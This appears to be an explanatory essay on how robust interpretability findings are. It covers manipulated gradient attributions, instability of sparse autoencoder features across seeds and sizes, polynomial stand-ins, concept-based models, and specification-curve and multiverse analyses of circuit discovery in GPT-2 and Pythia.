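To test this on images, Anders and colleagues trained a copy of a network to match the original's outputs while producing attributions that look like the number 42. Accuracy changed by about 0.2 percent. The attributions closely resembled the target, with a similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical.

Their simplest example is a bank whose loan model has a weight of 0.9 on gender and 0.1 on income. The bank adds a third feature, taxes paid, which is always 0.4 times income. It then adds 1,000 × (0.4 × income − taxes) to the score. This term is zero for every applicant, so no decision changes, but the weights are now 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1,000 for taxes. Anyone who ranked the features by attribution would conclude that gender hardly mattered.

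Extreme-bounds analysis would have detected this trick. Across all linear models that produce the same applicant scores, the weights on income and taxes can each take any value, but the weight on gender is always 0.9.

A nonlinear model could hide gender from a gradient-based check as well. With gender g coded as 1 or −1, the bank could replace 0.9·g with 0.9 × (1.5·g − 0.5·g³). The two expressions are equal for every applicant, but the second has a gradient of zero at both values of g. Switching g from −1 to 1 still raises the score by 1.8. Outputs for realistic inputs are therefore much harder to manipulate than gradients.

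Anders and colleagues proposed keeping only the part of the gradient that runs along the data surface. In the example where x1 and x2 are always equal, this part is the same for both models, because raising both inputs by one unit raises either model's prediction by one. Their projected attributions were much harder to manipulate, but the method requires estimating the surface first, which took about 48 hours on four graphics processors for one image dataset. The projection also doesn't protect against small, rapid oscillations in the model's output along the surface.

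Madsen and colleagues later proposed training the model on the altered inputs that an attribution method uses. They also note that gradients become more informative if training pushes the model to be locally linear.

Ordinary training doesn't search for functions like these, so an unlimited range over all functions isn't evidence that ordinary networks vary this much. But because that range is unlimited, any finite bounds on a network's gradients depend partly on the restrictions the analyst chose, such as an architecture, a training procedure or a limit on how sharply the output can change. The analyst should report those restrictions with the bounds, as with a minimum R-squared.

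### Features from sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that tries to supply the missing list of internal features. It takes the activations of one layer, meaning the numbers the layer computes for a given input, and rewrites them as a sum of learned directions:

activations ≈ constant + f1·d1 + f2·d2 + …

The dictionary may contain many thousands of directions, but only a few have a nonzero coefficient f for any one input. If each direction corresponded to one concept, the coefficients could serve as covariates.

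*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) tests whether there is one correct list of features, which would have to be unique, complete and made up of features that cannot be split. It compares eight sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for the same layer of GPT-2 Small, an early language model, with between 768 and 98,304 features. Adding features from a larger SAE to a smaller one often improved the reconstruction, so the smaller SAE was incomplete. For example, the SAE with 1,536 features had a feature for the phrase "make sure" that had no counterpart in the SAE with 768.

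Larger dictionaries have a different problem. Leask and colleagues trained another SAE on the directions of a 49,152-feature dictionary and found that many of those directions could be split. A feature for Albert Einstein split into directions for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E.

A small dictionary for images of coloured shapes might have three features for colours and three for shapes. A larger one might have nine features, one for each combination, such as "blue square". Each image then needs only one active feature instead of two, so training rewards the larger dictionary for being sparser, although it contains no new information.

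Extreme-bounds analysis has the coding problem again here, because the bounds depend on the dictionary. Dropping "blue" removes something different from dropping "blue square". Leamer and Leonard solve this by allowing every linear combination, but here that would allow every direction the dictionary can form, leaving no list of separate concepts. Leask and colleagues instead recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing one that suits the task, a choice they describe as subjective.

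The list can also change when the dictionary size stays the same. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, varied only the random seed. They counted a feature as shared if it had a close match in the other run, both in the direction that detects it and in the direction it adds to the reconstruction. Only 30% of features were shared for an SAE with 131,000 features trained on the language model Llama 3 8B, and 42% for one with about 33,000 features trained on the much smaller Pythia 160M. Even across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the features appeared in only one.

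Earlier results were more encouraging. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported, from two seeds, that its training runs were robust to the seed. Paulo and Belrose note that earlier work on GPT-2 found more than 90% of features shared. That work used smaller dictionaries and a different type of SAE, and this type was also more stable in Paulo and Belrose's own tests.

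*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports on 96 SAEs with 16,384 features each, all trained on the same layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Most features came back in nearly every run, while a smaller group came back in almost none. The average is much higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, but the models, dictionary sizes and matching rules all differ.

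Gerasimov and colleagues also found that removing some of the features that reappeared damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's next-token predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable features. The unstable features tended to respond to surface patterns such as punctuation and word fragments.

The individual unstable features differed between runs, but together they covered much the same region of the activation space each time. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that each SAE describes this region with a different set of axes. Likewise, in the two-feature example, the sum of the slopes was more stable than either slope. A claim about the whole group of unstable features may therefore be robust even if claims about individual features are not.

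A stable list of features may still be the wrong one. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) raises the question of how trained SAEs compare with random baselines, and Madsen and colleagues report that the baselines matched fully trained SAEs on sparse probing and causal editing. Zhang and Wang evaluated hundreds of SAEs and found that the features with the largest share of the activation were less interpretable and more redundant than the rest. Redundancy is a particular problem for regression slopes because the estimated effect can shift between two features with nearly the same direction, much as it does between correlated covariates.

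### Polynomial regression as a stand-in

Another option is to replace the network with a model that has what the network lacks. *Polynomial Regression as an Alternative to Neural Nets* (Cheng, Matloff and colleagues, 2018) argues that ordinary networks are essentially polynomial regressions. If each hidden unit squares its input, the first layer produces quadratic functions of the features, the second produces polynomials of degree four, and the third produces polynomials of degree eight. Polynomials can also approximate the activation functions that real networks use, at least over a limited range.

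Cheng and colleagues call this a "loose correspondence" and describe their argument as informal. They reported that polynomials predicted at least as well as networks on every dataset they tried. Their argument covers general feedforward networks but leaves specialised designs for images and text to future work.

Knaeble and colleagues cite the correspondence, and they can apply their exact search to a polynomial because it is linear in its parameters. But the resulting bounds describe polynomials fitted to the data and may not hold for the network. A polynomial can reproduce the network's outputs almost perfectly and still have different gradients, as the sine wave example shows.

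The stand-in may also predict less well. *Estimating Parameters of Structural Models Using Neural Networks* (2025) describes a network that estimates the parameters of economic models from summary statistics. Replacing it with lasso polynomials increased the bias, to about twice the network's even with fourth-degree polynomials.

The number of terms also grows quickly. Ten features give 65 terms at degree two and 285 at degree three, and a small image of 784 pixels gives 308,504 at degree two. As in Minier's growth regressions, a single coefficient would no longer describe the whole effect of x, so an analyst would have to bound a combination of coefficients.

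Correlations among the terms widen the bounds further. Cheng and colleagues predicted the same problem inside networks and measured it with the variance inflation factor, 1/(1 − R²_j). The range of a slope over near-optimal linear models widens with the square root of this factor. In a network with 64 units per hidden layer, the factor averaged 4.4 in the first layer and 54 in the second. If an analyst used those units as covariates, the range of a typical slope would be roughly 3.5 times as wide in the second layer as in the first, for the same tolerance.

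In the final layer the average exceeded 10 trillion, probably because the ten outputs are class probabilities that add up to one, so any nine determine the tenth.

### Models with a fixed list of concepts

Instead of searching for a list after training, developers can build one in. In August 2026, Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs described Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. Before training it, they compiled a library of more than 33,000 named concepts and used software to label the training text with them. The model splits its final internal state into known concepts from this library, unknown concepts that it learns for itself, and a residual. The score for each possible output token is then an exact sum:

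score = Σ (activation of concept × weight of concept for that token) + residual

In Steerling-8B, a concept's activation depends on the text, but its weight for a given token is the same for every text. This restores a discrete list with a constant slope for each entry. The model also learns by filling in masked tokens, so an input with a hidden token resembles its training inputs.

Its input attributions are less secure. They average gradients along a path from the mask to the actual token, but the model was trained only on the two ends. The points in between are mixtures of a mask and a token, which never occur in the training text, although Madsen and colleagues describe the path as made up of states the model was trained on.

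Different training runs still produce different parameters. Madsen and colleagues argue that the fixed list, the shared mask and the additive formula constrain the set of possible models. These constraints make runs easier to compare, since each has an entry for "sports", but the weight on that entry could still vary between runs. The entry might also mean something slightly different in each run. Madsen and colleagues warn that a variable labelled "sports" could also carry hidden information about gender.

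The known and unknown concepts together accounted for 85% of the total size of the contributions after initial training and 89% after instruction training, and the known concepts alone accounted for less. Instruction training also increased the measured overlap between the known and unknown parts from 1.55 to 2.86. Overlap matters because near-optimal models could shift credit between a known concept and an unknown one, just as they can between x1 and x2.

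### Where the check carries over

The closest match is a network that takes a table of named inputs. With ten inputs, an analyst could train 20 small networks on each of the 1,024 subsets, or 20,480 in all. For each network that includes income and meets a minimum accuracy, the analyst could record the average change in output when income rises by a fixed amount that is realistic for the people in the data. The smallest and largest averages would be an empirical version of the extreme bounds. As in the retraining experiments, only a change of sign would be conclusive.

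Linear probes come closer to the original method. A linear probe is a linear model that predicts a property, such as whether a sentence's sentiment is positive, from a network's internal activations. If the analyst fits the probe by least squares, with one chosen feature to test and 30 others as covariates, the exact search can cover all 2^30 subsets of the covariates.

That search does not cover logistic regression probes, but the analyst can still find the range of a slope over near-optimal probes with a fixed set of features. The logistic loss is convex (bowl-shaped), so standard optimisation software can find the smallest and largest slopes that keep the loss below a limit.

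These bounds apply to the probe, and the network may work differently. Madsen and colleagues point out that a network may ignore information even when a probe detects it with perfect accuracy. To learn whether the network uses a feature, researchers have to change that feature inside the network and measure the effect on the output.

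## Varying the analyst's choices in circuit studies

Researchers who look for circuits test how their findings depend on the analyst's choices. A circuit is a subgraph of a network's components said to produce a particular behaviour. A claim about a circuit describes a single trained network, so other networks trained on the same data can't refute it, but two analysts who study the same behaviour in the same network should reach compatible conclusions. Instead of choosing which covariates to include, as in a regression, they choose such things as how to disrupt a signal and how large an effect must be to count. Another analyst can vary those choices systematically.

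### From covariates to specifications

A specification is one complete set of analytic choices that yields one result, and the list of covariates is only one of those choices. *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* (Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues, 2016) proposed running every reasonable combination of data-preparation choices. Its example was a study of 275 women that had reported that single women were less religious on fertile days of their cycle, while women in relationships were more religious (p = 0.012). The original researchers had to decide which days were fertile, whether a woman who was dating counted as single, and whom to exclude. Steegen and colleagues took alternatives from published work, much of it by the original researchers, which gave 120 versions of the data. Only seven, about 6%, produced a significant result. That is close to what chance would produce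 if there were no effect, although 120 analyses of the same women are not independent tests.

Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015), in *Specification Curve*, name extreme-bounds analysis as the existing method most similar to theirs. They vary all the analytic choices instead of only the covariates, and plot the estimates from lowest to highest, marking the choices behind each one. For a disputed claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people, they ran 1,728 specifications. The estimates ranged from one fewer death to 12 more. About 20 were negative, which would be enough to make the effect fragile in Leamer's sense, but these required an unusual combination of choices. Only 37 specifications supported the claim with a significant result, which was a bigger problem for it.

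Simonsohn and colleagues test the whole curve at once by shuffling the names among the storms many times, rerunning every specification, and comparing the real curve with the shuffled ones. The published version, *Specification curve analysis* (2020), applies the method to three findings and concludes that one is robust, one is weak and one is not robust at all.

The result depends on which specifications the analyst considers reasonable. Simonsohn and colleagues point out that adding a covariate often changes what an effect means, while changing the rule for outliers usually matters less. Short and colleagues (2026), in a guide to multiverse analysis, note that researchers can often defend their choices but rarely have a strong theoretical reason for them. In circuit studies, it can be hard to tell whether a choice is arbitrary or changes the question being studied.

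### How researchers find a circuit

Many circuit studies use the indirect object task, in which a language model has to work out who receives something. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which move information between words, and 12 MLP blocks, which process it at each word. An edge is a connection through which one component reads another's output. A typical search has four steps:

1. Run the model on a prompt such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", where the next word should be "Mary".
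2. Run it on a corrupted prompt with the same structure but three unrelated names, so that no name is the right answer.
3. Run the first prompt again, but replace the signal along one edge with its value from the corrupted run. The edge's score is the change in the output, such as how much the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" shrinks.
4. Average each edge's score over many prompts and keep the edges above a threshold.

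Testing every edge this way is slow, so many researchers estimate the scores from gradients, a method called edge attribution patching. Another method, ACDC, goes through the edges one at a time and removes an edge if doing so changes the output by less than a threshold. The analyst then disrupts everything outside the circuit and measures the circuit's faithfulness, which is how well it reproduces the full model's behaviour.

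Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same procedure. The best-known circuit for the indirect object task had a published faithfulness of 87%. When Miller and colleagues disrupted individual edges instead of whole components, the median faithfulness rose well above 100%, meaning that the circuit gave the right name a larger lead over the wrong one than the full model did.

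Some of these choices change what the circuit has to explain. Miller and colleagues describe a tiny model, compiled from a known program, that calculates what share of the characters so far are x's. One edge carries only information about position, which is the same for every text. Replacing its signal with the signal from another text therefore changes nothing, and the edge is not part of the circuit. Setting the signal to zero destroys that information, which makes the edge part of the circuit. Both answers are correct, but for different definitions of the task. Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman raised the same problem about regressions that estimate different quantities.

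### Edge scores as estimates

Even with a fixed procedure, the circuit depends on which prompts the analyst uses. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat an edge's average score as an estimate from a sample. An edge's effect can be calculated exactly for a single pair of prompts, but in GPT-2 small the standard deviation of these exact scores across prompts was often about half their mean. With edge attribution patching, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

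Averaging over prompts reduces this noise, but what remains can still move edges across the threshold and change the circuit. Suppose an edge's true average score is 5% above the threshold and the standard deviation across prompts equals the mean. With 100 prompts, the standard error is about 10% of the mean, so the edge would fall below the threshold in roughly a third of samples. A circuit with many edges near the threshold will therefore change from sample to sample.

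Méloux and colleagues measured how much circuits change when the prompts change, using three tasks in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They compared circuits by their Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. The index averaged 0.56 when they resampled the prompts with the bootstrap, which means that two circuits of 100 edges each would share about 72. It averaged 0.79 for newly generated datasets and 0.80 for paraphrased prompts, but the paraphrasing test left out one task, so its average is not strictly comparable with the others.

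Changing the method had larger effects. On a task in which the model has to name a later year than the one in the prompt, Méloux and colleagues tried seven settings on the instruction-tuned Llama model. Six of the resulting circuits were about equally faithful, disagreeing with the full model on 19% or 20% of prompts. But one of these had 10 edges, another had 28, and the two shared only three. The circuits for the indirect object task also overlapped little, but they disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts, and differences between circuits that fail this often are much less informative.

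Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average Jaccard index is above 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrap samples. This test would detect sensitivity to the sample but not to the method.

### Crossing seven choices

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, varied the method and the sample together. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems work, and Mahale asked whether two competent analysts with the same tool would file the same statement. The study used GPT-2 small and the indirect object task, and varied seven choices:

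- the objective used to score edges
- the way of disrupting a signal
- the type of corrupted prompt
- the metric for evaluating the circuit
- the threshold
- the wording of the prompts
- the random seed, which determined which prompts entered the sample

Every option came from a published implementation. Mahale planned 18,480 specifications, but one of the seven scoring objectives crashed in the software library, which left 15,840. In 8,279 of these, no circuit met the threshold. The other 7,561 produced circuits, and a fixed program turned each circuit into a statement about its dominant layers and its size.

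| Dominant layers | Sparse circuit | Moderate circuit | Distributed circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 6.3% | 0.5% | 41.1% |
| Middle | 3.6% | 3.7% | 1.2% |
| Late | 28.5% | 8.7% | 6.5% |

The two most common statements contradict each other, since one attributes the behaviour to a distributed circuit in the early layers and the other to a sparse circuit in the late layers. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their edges.

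### The flip rate

Mahale summarises the disagreement as a flip rate, the probability that two specifications chosen at random give different statements:

flip rate = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / [N(N − 1)]

The flip rate is 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / [N(N − 1)], where N is the number of specifications and n_c is the number that give statement c. If five of ten specifications point to the early layers, three to the late layers and two to the middle, the sum is 5×4 + 3×2 + 2×1 = 28 and N(N − 1) is 90, so the flip rate is 1 − 28/90, or 69%.

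In the full study, the flip rate was 73.2%, out of a maximum of about 89% for nine possible statements. Mahale had decided in advance to treat any rate above 20% as unstable. An 89-to-11 split between two statements would give a rate of roughly 20%. Mahale also proposed filing a statement only if at least 80% of specifications agree on it, or more under stricter standards, and 41.1% agreed on the most common statement.

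The flip rate depends on how many specifications disagree, whereas Leamer's bounds depend only on the most extreme ones. The difference is easiest to see with ten specifications that each give a positive or negative slope:

| Positive and negative slopes | Leamer's test | Share with the commonest sign | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | robust | 100% | 0% |
| 9 and 1 | fragile | 90% | 20% |
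| 5 and 5 | fragile | 50% | 56% |

The third column is a simplified version of Sala-i-Martin's measure. The flip rate weights every specification equally, so near-copies of one option can change the result considerably, as with equally weighted decision trees. Exact copies would not change the extreme bounds.

### Where the disagreement comes from

Comparing only specifications that used the same metric reduced the flip rate to 59.4%. Fixing any other single choice left it above 70%, so standardising one step would not make analysts agree.

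Circuit size mattered more. Mahale's circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 of the model's 32,491 edges. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size and reduced the statement to the dominant layers, the flip rate fell from 73.2% to 27.1%. The lower rate is the better estimate of how much analysts would disagree about where the behaviour is located, because the higher rate also includes disagreements about size.

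With the size description left in the statement, pairs of equal-sized circuits produced different statements 27.5% of the time, but this average combines very different cases. Pairs with up to 2,000 edges differed about 45% of the time, while all 2,692 circuits with 5,000 or more edges produced the same statement. The agreement among the largest circuits may not be informative, because even a random set of 1,000 edges touches all 156 components and can produce only one statement.

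Discovered circuits carried some information. At equal sizes, their flip rate was 27.5%, compared with 42.3% for randomly chosen edges. Without the adjustment for size, they looked less stable than the random edges.

The missing specifications are a more serious limitation. The threshold rule discarded 52.3% of the grid. It removed 78% of the specifications that used sufficiency (whether the circuit can reproduce the behaviour alone) but only 0.3% of those that used comprehensiveness (how much damage removing the circuit does). Comprehensiveness therefore accounts for 52% of the surviving specifications instead of the planned 25%. The flip rate might be higher or lower in a balanced set.

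The study also covers only one model and one task. Mahale planned a replication on Pythia-160m, a model of similar size from another family, but had not run it when the paper came out in August 2026.

### Several explanations that all fit

Better sampling and agreed settings would not help if one network has several equally valid explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether this happens in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

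They found 85 circuits inside this network that each computed XOR perfectly on its own. They then looked for logical operations, such as AND and OR, that matched the activity of each neuron in a circuit. The circuits had an average of about 536 valid interpretations each. This is possible because there are several ways to compute XOR. For example, a network could check that at least one input is true and that they are not both true, or it could check whether only the first is true, check whether only the second is true, and combine the results.

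They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for parts of the network that behaved like the algorithms' steps under intervention. Both algorithms passed this test perfectly, in a total of 159 placements. The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, but only up to about four functions.

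These networks had only two inputs and very simple tasks, so the counts are weak evidence of how many explanations a language model would have. The result does show that an explanation can pass the usual tests without being the only one that does. Unlike sampling noise, this ambiguity would remain with unlimited data.

As Méloux and colleagues point out, someone who only wants to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation. But to claim that a behaviour happens in one particular place, the explanation must be unique, or at least the valid explanations must all locate the behaviour there. The closest equivalent to a robust slope would be a component that appears in every valid circuit.

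### Different circuits with the same function

Two circuits can contain different edges and still carry out the same computation, in which case low overlap between them exaggerates how much analysts disagree. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* with a copying task. A model sees a sequence such as A B C D, later sees A B C, and has to predict D. They used ACDC to extract 75 circuits from five Pythia models, running it separately for words of different frequencies.

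In the largest model, circuits for different frequency bands had an average Jaccard index of 0.37. This low overlap may not mean that the model handles rare and common words differently, because three extractions for the same band also differed, with only 21% to 27% of edges appearing in all three. Accuracy barely changed when Bayat Makou and colleagues tested one extraction's circuit on another's data.

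They then started with the edges common to all conditions and added those that ACDC had found for only one band. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on that band and by 73 points on the others. The supposedly specialised edges therefore helped with all words almost equally. Across the five models, the gain on the other bands was 81% to 97% of the gain on the original band.

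A control experiment showed that the test could detect a real difference. Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small models to follow one of two rules, depending on a cue. One rule was to copy an answer from the prompt, and the other was to recall it from a memorised table. In six models, separate tests confirmed that the rules used different components. In these models, the edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

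Mahale replies that the circuits in the seven-choice study did not behave alike. Pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong on 60% of prompts, but Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.015. The circuits succeeded on similar numbers of prompts, but the prompts they succeeded on overlapped little more than chance would predict.

The low kappa between circuits is weaker evidence of different mechanisms than it appears. Mahale's smallest circuits were right only 51% of the time, which is close to chance if the test is whether the circuit prefers the correct name to the other one. Circuits that barely work would make unrelated errors whatever mechanism they came from. The most accurate circuits were right about 95% of the time, so they usually agreed, and their low kappa reflects only a few errors.

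One of Bayat Makou and colleagues' results has a similar problem. In the four larger models, pairs of circuits agreed on 78% to 93% of individual examples. But the circuits were right 88% to 96% of the time, so they would have agreed on about 79% to 92% of examples even if their errors were unrelated. The experiments that moved edges between frequency bands are much better evidence.

The two studies also varied different things. Bayat Makou and colleagues mostly kept the method fixed and changed the input words. When they replaced ACDC with a gradient-based method at the same circuit size, accuracy in the four larger models fell from 88–96% to 2–15%. Different runs of one good method can therefore find interchangeable circuits even if different methods do not.

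Accuracy also depends on how strictly the analyst tests the circuit. Many studies use a looser test that keeps all the outgoing edges of any component in the circuit, including edges that the search did not select. In the largest Pythia model, keeping these extra edges raised the accuracy of the edges common to all conditions by 85 percentage points. A circuit that passes the looser test may not be able to do the task with only its own edges.

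Mahale's grid would be more informative if every circuit first had to reach the same minimum accuracy using only its own edges, much as Granger and Uhlig require regressions to reach a minimum R-squared. If the circuits that passed still pointed to different layers, an analyst could use the transfer test to find out whether they were different mechanisms or different routes through the same one.
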